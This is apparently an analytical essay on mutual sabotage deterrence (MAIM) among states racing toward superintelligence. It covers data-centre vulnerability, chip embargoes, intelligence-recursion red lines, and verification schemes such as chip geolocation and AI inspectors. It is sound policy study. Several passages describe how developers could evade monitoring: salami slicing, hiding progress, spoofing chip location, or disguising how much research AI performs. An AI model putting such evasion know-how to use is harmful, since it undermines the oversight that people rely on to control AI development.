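Better AI could make such attacks more effective. In a June 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quoted General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos, the Anthropic model that Pimpale also cites, broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti gives no details of the test, and he has a cause to promote, since he runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If the account is accurate, AI can now find ways into networks that governments have spent years protecting. But breaking in is only the first step, and Stuxnet's makers also had to understand the machines they wanted to damage.

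Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws and fix them first. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that a well-funded AI project could assign so many AI systems to fixing bugs that even a state's top-priority operation would struggle to sabotage it. The paper treats the balance between attack and defence as unknown, but says it matters especially between great powers because neither side can count on having far greater resources.

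The leader in AI would have an advantage in defending against hacking. A state that considers sabotage because it is falling behind has weaker AI than the project it wants to stop, and that project can use its AI to defend itself. Hacking should therefore work best before the leader has pulled far ahead. The leader's defences may be uneven, however, since a data centre also depends on power stations and other equipment that its owner may not control and cannot quickly replace.

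### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israel's air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a successful preventive attack. The aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor before it began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, spread across several sites that its enemies knew much less about than the large, visible reactor. Inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear effort or made a slow effort more determined.

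The attacks on Iran have been much larger. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program have varied widely from the start. In June 2025, a leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said a week later that it was one to two years.

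The later estimates are no closer together. In Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than 40 years, doubts that the damage will delay Iran by more than another two or three years. He thinks Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs, and most of the equipment. Experts quoted in the Israeli Ynet report *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (August 2026) thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year.

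These figures partly measure different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry may take years, but one bomb needs only a small part of the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the attacks, Iran had declared 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

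The best evidence that the strikes worked comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had seen no repairs at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. The programme's main plants had therefore gone unrepaired for well over a year, which is more than a brief interruption. The threat of further strikes may have contributed, since Iran has little reason to rebuild a plant that its enemies would bomb again.

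But Grossi could only speak about the sites his agency knew of and could observe. Inspectors have had almost no access since the first attacks and cannot verify what happened to the enriched uranium. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الطاقة الذرية": لا أحد يعرف مصير اليورانيوم المخصب في إيران* adds that the IAEA doesn't know exactly where Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. The main enrichment halls at nearby Natanz were already underground when an explosion in 2020, widely blamed on Israel, wrecked a centrifuge workshop there. In response, Iran began tunnelling into Pickaxe Mountain, where it planned to build a replacement.

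An AI project is easier to restart after an attack than a nuclear programme, because developers can keep copies of model weights, while Iran couldn't copy its uranium. But a short delay may matter more in AI because the field changes so quickly. A country that has wanted a bomb for decades can wait two more years, but a single attack that set an AI project back seven months would erase a seven-month lead.

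### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence of how a large data centre would recover from a military attack. At the beginning of March, Iranian drones hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that another had landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems then caused further damage.

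The damage inside the buildings was smaller than the length of the outage might suggest. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, cites an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. At the worst-hit site in the UAE, the attack put 14 server racks out of action and affected five more. The building also had significant structural damage, and its cooling had failed. The document describes an indirect hit and a minor fire at the second UAE site, which is less severe than AWS's public statement implied.

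Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026) said on 2 March that it would take at least a day. At the end of April, AWS still expected it to take several more months. On 15 September, more than six months after the attack, neither the Bahrain region nor the UAE region was fully working. AWS announced that day that it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

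Continued fighting was partly to blame. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 or 24 March, and another fire followed at the start of April. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver. AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of one zone, but the attacks damaged several zones in the same region.

Most customers, however, had moved their work elsewhere before AWS declared the losses permanent. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully restored its services. The attack destroyed much of the infrastructure but did not disable businesses that had copies of their systems and somewhere else to run them.

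An AI developer could easily keep copies of its weights, but finding somewhere else to run them would be much harder. Careem needed a small share of a global cloud, whereas a leading training run may need more chips than any other site has free. Suppose an attack destroys a site that takes six months to replace, and progress is proportional to computing power. A developer with a seven-month lead and no other chips would end up one month ahead. If half its capacity were elsewhere, it would work at half speed for those six months and end up four months ahead.

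The case is an imperfect guide to an attack by a great power. The AWS sites were ordinary commercial ones, and Amazon could serve many of the affected customers from other countries, so it had less reason to hurry than a government that thought its survival depended on AI. That government might rebuild sooner. But its enemy might have much more powerful weapons than Iran's drones, and could attack again during repairs. For a large site without a substitute, a delay of more than six months now looks realistic.

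### Pressure on the chip supply

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to withhold without using force. Miotti describes the supply chain as unusually narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and the leading designs come overwhelmingly from the American company Nvidia. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block this supply for months or years.

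The UAE's reliance on American chips shows how much power a supplier can have. In July 2026 the United States allowed the country's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, to buy advanced American chips without an export licence. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies first, and that the rule does not explain how they would do so. Almost all of the chips come from Nvidia, and its rivals AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. The American government could therefore delay the country's AI plans by refusing to approve sales.

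A chip embargo does not affect the chips a rival already has. Hendrycks and colleagues write that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. A developer that expected to double its chips within a year, and received none, would end the year with half the computing power it had planned but no less than it started with. It could also keep finding more efficient methods. An embargo can therefore help slow a project over several years, but it is a poor way to stop one that is close to success.

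The pressure is also far from mutual. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, so they can cut off China by refusing to sell. China cannot do the same to American companies through trade rules alone. It could try to interrupt production in Taiwan, but that would require a blockade or an attack and would harm buyers everywhere.

### Spreading out and digging in

The states most exposed to attack are already trying to make their data centres harder to destroy. G42 is building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, and the original plan put 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single site of 26 square kilometres. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering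 adding air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, will largely go ahead as planned. G42 said only that work was progressing and that it kept the details under review.

Spreading a training run across distant sites slows it down. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, an article in the French technology press, explains that the thousands of chips training a large model continually exchange the results of their calculations. When the chips are far apart, these exchanges take longer and the chips spend more time waiting, so the same budget buys less useful computing. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better methods will reduce this delay, until developers eventually no longer need a big data centre to advance beyond today's best models. The large, visible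 targets on which MAIM depends would then become much less important.

Spreading a project across several sites protects its capacity better than it protects a particular training run. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of five sites, independently, its chance of destroying all five is 59%. But if a training run needs all five sites working together, losing any one interrupts it. An attacker with a 10% chance of disabling each site would have a 41% chance of disabling at least one. If only one were lost, the developers could continue more slowly on the other four, provided they had designed the system to allow it.

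Moving data centres underground is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building the largest ones deep underground would take three to five times as long as on the surface and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Removing the heat and adding many more chips later would also be difficult. The project would still face hackers and insiders, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction. Data centres already exist in old mines, bunkers and caves. The UAE also has plans to use its mountains, but for facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as military data. Nobody has yet shown that a state could put a whole leading AI cluster underground at a tolerable cost.

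Even modest precautions could help a state a good deal. It could store copies of its model weights in several protected places, keep spare parts for power and cooling, and reserve some chips at another site. These measures would not save a data centre from a missile, but they would shorten the delay after a strike, and a rival would find most of them hard to detect. There is therefore a strong case that the buildings are vulnerable, but a much weaker one that the project as a whole is.

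### Should states leave their data centres exposed?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to fortify large data centres, and to reach formal understandings that they won't. They worry that even rumours of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was coming. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that hardened its projects and refused inspections and talks would give its rivals ample evidence of hostile intentions.

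The Gulf attacks make this advice difficult to follow. A data centre may have to survive drones from a regional enemy even if its owner has no interest in superintelligence, so a rival that treated every such precaution as evidence of a bid for dominance would often be wrong. Iran has continued to threaten companies it considers complicit with the United States and Israel, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In the same article, Sam Winter-Levy calls data centres "soft targets" because they are large, easy to find and hard to protect against drones. An executive at Oracle, an American cloud company, told The National that the company was reluctant to reveal where all its Gulf sites were (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

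States might still be able to distinguish between kinds of protection. Nets and jamming equipment can stop cheap drones but would do little against a hypersonic missile, whereas burying an entire training cluster would mainly protect it against a powerful state. An agreement could permit nets and jammers but forbid burying clusters, much as the ABM Treaty allowed each side a small number of interceptors. Air defences would be harder to classify, because systems bought to stop Iranian missiles might also stop some of a great power's missiles. States and companies may limit hardening even without an agreement, since Winter-Levy points out that it is expensive and makes data centres less profitable.

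*Against racing to AGI* expects security against hackers and insiders to improve as AI becomes more valuable, partly because better surveillance will help catch insiders. If rivals can no longer disrupt a project covertly, only the threat of a missile strike will remain. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there, and the exchange could end in nuclear war. The argument holds even if security is imperfect, as long as one frightened state can no longer do enough damage by other means.

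The argument is persuasive about where the danger is heading, but it probably overstates how completely the alternatives would disappear. Any organisation that employs people is still at risk from insiders, and the United States, at least, could still restrict chips. A state such as China would have the most difficulty if it fell behind, because it would face the best AI defences and has little control over the supply of chips. A missile strike might not solve its problem either, because the weights and the staff's knowledge could survive, and the developer might resume work at another site with the two countries already at war.

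The advice to build far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, is easier to follow because models do not have to be trained near their users. But a government might be more willing to attack a remote site because it would expect fewer deaths. Supporters of MAIM can answer that this makes the threat of a strike more believable, and so makes a strike less likely to be needed.

A strike on a data centre far from cities could still do wide damage if the site is near something important or has other important uses. The first phase of the UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, so a missile that missed the data centre might kill some of them. The campus's builders also intend it to give the country's government agencies and businesses access to advanced AI. To keep the damage from a strike small, a state would have to separate its most dangerous training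 projects from military bases and from the computers that run everyday services.

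## Could a rival see the danger in time and say where the line is?

Separating dangerous projects from everyday computing would help only if a rival could tell them apart. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI systems that design the next model. But deterrence needs a red line that a developer cannot get around, its rivals can monitor and both sides understand.

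### What shows from outside

A government worried about a rival's AI would want to know about the rival's computing capacity, training runs, new methods and use of AI to do research. The table gives a rough judgement of how visible each is.

| What a rival wants to know | What it can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, chip sales | What the chips are doing |
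| Training runs | Perhaps changes in electricity use | The purpose of the run and the quality of the model |
| New methods | Published papers and released models | Anything the developer keeps secret |
| Use of AI researchers | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | How much of the research AI does, and how much faster it goes |

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. They also report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests, which would make chips a good guide to ability. But the correlation is across models of vastly different sizes, so it is much less useful for judging which of two leading projects is ahead when both have about the same number of chips.

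Better methods, which satellites can't photograph, let a developer do more with the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly methods improve. Several suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to between a third and a tenth of what it was. The supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. On those figures, a rival that counted every chip correctly would still miss between half and two-thirds of the progress, measured in doublings.

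Watching for one enormous training run would not be enough either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

AI's own contribution to the research is the hardest part to observe. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that takes evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research.

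### Arnold's critique

Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM, written for AI Frontiers in August 2025, centres on whether the United States and China can watch each other's projects well enough to make it work. He finds the proposal compelling in outline but doubts that they can. A government might attack a harmless project (a false positive). In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. A government might also miss a dangerous project (a false negative) because its spies never hear about a powerful new kind of model.

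Arnold thinks governments may watch the wrong things. The MAIM proposal's "big three" indicators are computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold adds a "second big three" of new algorithms, new model architectures and ways to learn from less data, and he would also track talent and energy. His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

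R1 is good evidence that outsiders can overlook an efficient method. It is weaker evidence that they would overlook a bid for dominance, because R1 roughly matched existing American models rather than surpassing them. But the world learned about R1 because DeepSeek released it, and a state seeking dominance might keep its models secret.

The problem is worse if AI advances quickly. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence, which would take minutes, hours or days. No intelligence agency could collect evidence, interpret it and persuade a government to act in that time. Even a slower breakthrough might come in a burst, leaving little time between the first signs and the finished system.

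A rival would also have many projects to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some with several sites, and there are more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task for now because Western companies have poor security. The United States can study the models Chinese companies publish openly, but Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to their government, which faces fewer legal limits on watching its own people.

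Spying can itself provoke a confrontation, because the target cannot be sure whether a rival is checking its progress or stealing its work. Each side therefore has reason to tighten its secrecy and to spread false information, perhaps with AI's help, that makes its own project look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. They are probably right, but this doesn't show that MAIM would work as a deterrent. Two states can race without knowing much about each other, whereas a threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if rivals can identify those projects.

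As with missile warning systems, reducing false alarms means missing more real threats, and vice versa. Suppose a state rates the harm from attacking a harmless project at 10 and the harm from failing to stop a dangerous one at 90. If sabotage would work, attacking is the better choice once the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects. If the harm from missing a dangerous project rises to 990, the threshold falls to 1%. The risk of war makes a mistaken attack more harmful and so raises the threshold, but a government that believes its survival is at stake will still tolerate many false alarms.

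### Intelligence recursion as the red line

The main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In a post that David Abecassis quotes in MIRI's essay, Hendrycks describes the line as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expects a recursion to be visible enough that rivals could disrupt it.

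Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. Writing software by itself is an acceptable use of AI, but the same AI might soon help produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If the gap between the two is small, rivals would need to monitor the project very closely and respond almost at once.

A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI already helps researchers, and Abecassis expects that help to grow smoothly, so no single increase would look like the start of a recursion.

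Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, raises other difficulties. A company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, even if it never aimed to. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, as people find better ways to use it. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

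Abecassis's most original objection is that the argument is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can monitor that line, which requires inspections. Abecassis suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. He regards this as unprecedented, and states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

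Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months or years, long enough for rivals to act. If the line still proved too late, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words such as "reasonable" also constrain people. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they think continued talks could sharpen a vague line. If talks failed, the developer would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

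These examples are of limited help with a recursion. The threat to answer a cyberattack doesn't specify how much damage is too much, but everyone would notice if the power grid failed. With a recursion, rivals would be unsure whether the forbidden act had happened at all. Courts can apply a vague standard because they can compel people to produce evidence, but no court can compel two rival powers to do so. Early sabotage would not warn a developer who mistook it for an accident.

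But the charge of circularity is a little too strong. States already spy on one another without any agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack, an office messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government could therefore learn something before it made a threat. How much it could learn depends on whether the companies themselves know how close they are to a recursion.

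### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. In September 2026 it introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured.

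About 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. One company therefore already has the "fleet of thousands" in Hendrycks's red line. Ordinary work there falls short of this proposed trigger for sabotage only because the red line also requires the work to be "fully automated".

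That phrase is hard to apply because AI research consists of many different jobs. Epoch AI, the research organisation that devised the scale, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI development and rated how far current AI automates each. If a company fully automated fifty of them and kept people in charge of the rest, it would be hard to say whether it had crossed the line. A company that wanted to stay just short of the line could require a person to approve each new model.

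More automation does not necessarily mean faster progress. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders had reason to be cautious about such statements, because METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found the conclusion about automated research in the company's February report inadequately supported. The report's argument relied partly on a small staff survey and left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

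In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data, METR published its own estimate that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement.

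METR's estimate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in August, because METR compared the pace of research with the past and Anthropic compared it with research done without AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI would be making the company about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The figures support Abecassis on the main point. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, yet progress had already sped up considerably. A rival that waited for full automation before acting might find that much of the acceleration it feared had already happened.

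### On which day?

Suppose three governments draw the line where AI leads 25%, 50% and 75% of a company's research, respectively. At Anthropic, the share rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. If that rate continued, the three governments would date the crossing to August 2026, February 2027 and August 2027. They would disagree by up to a year from the same figures, and people would still be supervising all of that work.

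A better line might be the start of what Cunningham and colleagues call a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. More capable AI finds better methods, which make the next AI more capable. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more effort. Progress accelerates only if the boost from better AI outweighs the added difficulty.

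They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since AI coding agents appeared, they estimate the gain has been roughly 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that halving the computing needed for a given ability adds about 4.5 points. Research becomes almost 50% more productive if each point adds 9% to productivity, and nearly twice as productive if each adds 15%. If steady progress requires research effort to double each time methods become twice as efficient, only the 15% figure is roughly enough. They therefore think the process is not yet self-sustaining, but they see signs that the effect is growing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

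Full automation is a poor marker for this point. In their model, progress could slow even with AI doing all the research, if new ideas became hard enough to find or computing ran short. They also point out that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. A rival could then sabotage a recursion that would never have produced a decisive weapon.

The change might also leave no visible trace when it happened. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

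reproduction number = (gain in later research productivity × share of the gain that gets through) ÷ (increase in difficulty)

If the surviving gain in research productivity, divided by the added difficulty of the next advance, is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that grow from one development cycle to the next, while below 1 the effect fades. Suppose an advance could make later research 12% more productive, but the next advance is 5% harder. If 40% of the gain survives the company's testing and review, productivity rises 4.8% and the ratio is 0.96. If 50% survives, productivity rises 6% and the ratio is 1.2.

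A company could therefore cross this threshold by reorganising how people check AI's work, without a new model or new chips. This is plausible, since human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can also begin too slowly to notice, and rapid progress can come simply from more money and chips. Companies that learn from one another might even cross the threshold together when none would alone, leaving no single project to sabotage.

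Nobody has measured Burtsev's number for a real company, but these models suggest the same conclusion as Anthropic's figures. With good access, investigators might be able to say that a company had crossed the threshold at some time in the past year, but they could not name the day. Deterrence can tolerate some vagueness of this kind, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but only if the developer and its rivals have roughly the same period in mind. If the developer thinks the danger is a year away and its rival thinks it began last month, the developer won't hold back and the rival may attack.

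### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres. The table compares these options with later ones, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Red line | How a rival could check | What it might miss | Cost of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Watch a small number of factories | Chips that already exist | Less computing for every use of AI |
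| Gathering many chips at one site | Satellites, sales records, inspections | Work spread across small sites | No very large sites, even for harmless services |
| Training with more than a set amount of computing | Inspectors or reliable logs | Improvements made after training | No larger models, but existing ones stay in use |
| Showing dangerous abilities in tests | Access to the model | Abilities that the tests overlook or the developer hides | Delay for models that fail |
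| Intelligence recursion | Access to the company's internal work | Gradual automation | Little, until AI can do nearly all the research |

Another advantage of the early lines is that a rival need not guess anyone's intentions. In Arnold's example, American officials mistake a Chinese cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. If both states had agreed to limit the number of chips at one site, an oversized cloud centre would break the agreement whatever its purpose. But harmless projects would have to stop as well. Abecassis accepts that his approach would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits.

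Better methods would also weaken a limit on chips. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after two years a site limited to 100,000 chips could do what now takes 900,000. States would have to keep lowering the limit. But the limit might weaken more slowly. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that methods for basic training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At the slower rate, 100,000 chips would do the work of 225,000 after two years. A limit would also leave companies with less computing for experiments, which could slow the search for better methods.

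Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once inspections exist, so the dispute is partly about the order of events. Abecassis has the better argument about what rivals could monitor. But an early line would require governments to give up large, certain benefits to avoid a danger that many of them still doubt. Abecassis himself notes that, apart from export controls, nobody yet seems to be using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

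### How states could check

To verify a limit on chips, states would first need to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each buyer and every later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the records. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, already used in nuclear inspections, would show whether the chips had been moved. Satellites would look for undeclared sites, and inspectors would confirm that owners had scrapped old chips.

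The chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times how long it takes to get back a reply that only that chip could produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. With several servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres. This is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building or what the chip is doing.

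Other features would restrict how people use the chips. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation, or it might connect only to chips on an approved list. It might also run finished models but be unable to train new ones. That last restriction would be a weak barrier to a recursion, because the AIs doing the research are finished models, and thousands of them could keep designing their successors on chips that can't train anything.

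Inspectors would have to look at the work itself to verify a ban on recursion, so Arnold's worry about theft matters most here. The AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would read the project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules, whereas a human inspector might remember valuable secrets. To trust the AI inspector, the host would want proof that it could not smuggle out information, and the visiting state would want proof that the host had not altered it or hidden some computers from it.

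These methods are at very different stages of development. Satellites, cameras and sales records need political agreement more than new technology. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have security features that engineers could adapt to check where the chips are, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such measures to be perfect. They call AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible" and present them as a tool for the far future. Arnold objects that the inspectors may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described the research on verification as early but promising. In June 2026 Anthropic was still calling for a verifiable way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause.

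METR's study of Anthropic is probably the nearest thing so far to an inspection for recursion. Conditions were unusually favourable, because Anthropic invited the investigators, let them interview staff and showed them results from unreleased models. The work still took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Diario Popular, METR could say only that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, after allowing for more sources of doubt than the confidence interval covered. If a recursion lasted six months, an inspection that long would use up almost half the time available to respond.

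Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's. A Chinese inspector would need similar access to rule out a recursion, but McCandlish's reason for withholding the details would apply most strongly to that inspector.

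## Would threats of sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's AI projects can still threaten to sabotage them. The rival may hold back, but if it carries on, the government must either give way or attack a nuclear power. Supporters of MAIM expect the threat to work often enough to make everyone safer, while critics, several of them at RAND, expect it to fail and make war more likely.

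### When racing stops paying

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a state would gain *G* by building superintelligence first. It expects its rivals to attack the project with probability *s*. An attack would stop the project with probability *d* and would also do further harm, *C*, whether or not it stopped the project. If the state stays out of the race, it neither gains nor loses. The project fails only if an attack stops it, so its chance of success is 1 − *sd*. The state does better to stay out when the expected harm exceeds the expected gain:

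*s* × *C* > (1 − *sd*) × *G*

Let *G* be 100 and *s* be 80%. If an attack has a 30% chance of stopping the project, the further harm must exceed 95 to deter the state. If the attack has a 90% chance, the harm must exceed only 35. A government whose sabotage is less likely to work must therefore threaten more punishment, such as bombing or a wider war. Such threats are harder to believe, because carrying them out would endanger the government that made them. For cyberattacks, the lower chance of success is more realistic, since developers could recover from many kinds of sabotage.

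Doubt about whether an attack will come matters even more. If the state thinks an attack is only 50% likely, the further harm must exceed 110 even when sabotage works 90% of the time.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state loses its project whether it halts or suffers sabotage. In the model, this means that *C* is zero. Racing then brings no extra loss and might succeed, so it is at least as good as stopping. This reasoning is correct if the project's cost is left out. But if the project costs 30 and nobody can recover the money, the state should stay out whenever its chance of success is below 30%. With sabotage that works 90% of the time, that chance is 28%, so the threat would deter the state without any further punishment. With sabotage that works 30% of the time, the chance is 76%, and the state would race. In practice, a state could put many of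 its chips to other uses, so it would lose less than it had spent.

The harm a government could credibly threaten depends on the method of attack. Delaney, considering how China might attack American AI projects, adds frequent assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear attacks to the escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues. The most extreme of these is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. He thinks the most extreme attacks are much less likely than the mildest.

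The inequality implies that the racing state holds back only if the probability of attack it expects reaches *G* ÷ (*C* + *dG*). The table uses invented values for three of these methods.

| Threat | Chance of stopping the project | Further harm | Probability of attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 5 | Even a certain attack would not deter |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 80% | 60 | 71% |
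| High-altitude nuclear explosion | 95% | 200 | 34% |

The threat of a cyberattack is believable but too mild to deter. The threat of a nuclear explosion would deter a state that saw a one-in-three chance of it happening, but few American leaders would expect China to risk its own destruction that way. Delaney notes that the United States might dismiss even smaller threats as bluffs, because China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

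Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" offers a way round this problem. Even a mild cyberattack may carry a risk of escalation that neither government controls. Suppose it has a 20% chance of leading to a war whose harm to the racing state would be 500. The expected further harm rises from 5 to 105, and a 75% chance of such an attack is then enough to deter. But nearly all of the deterrence now comes from the risk of war, so a government that relied on mild sabotage in this way would be risking the outcome it wanted MAIM to prevent.

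### Changing how a state races

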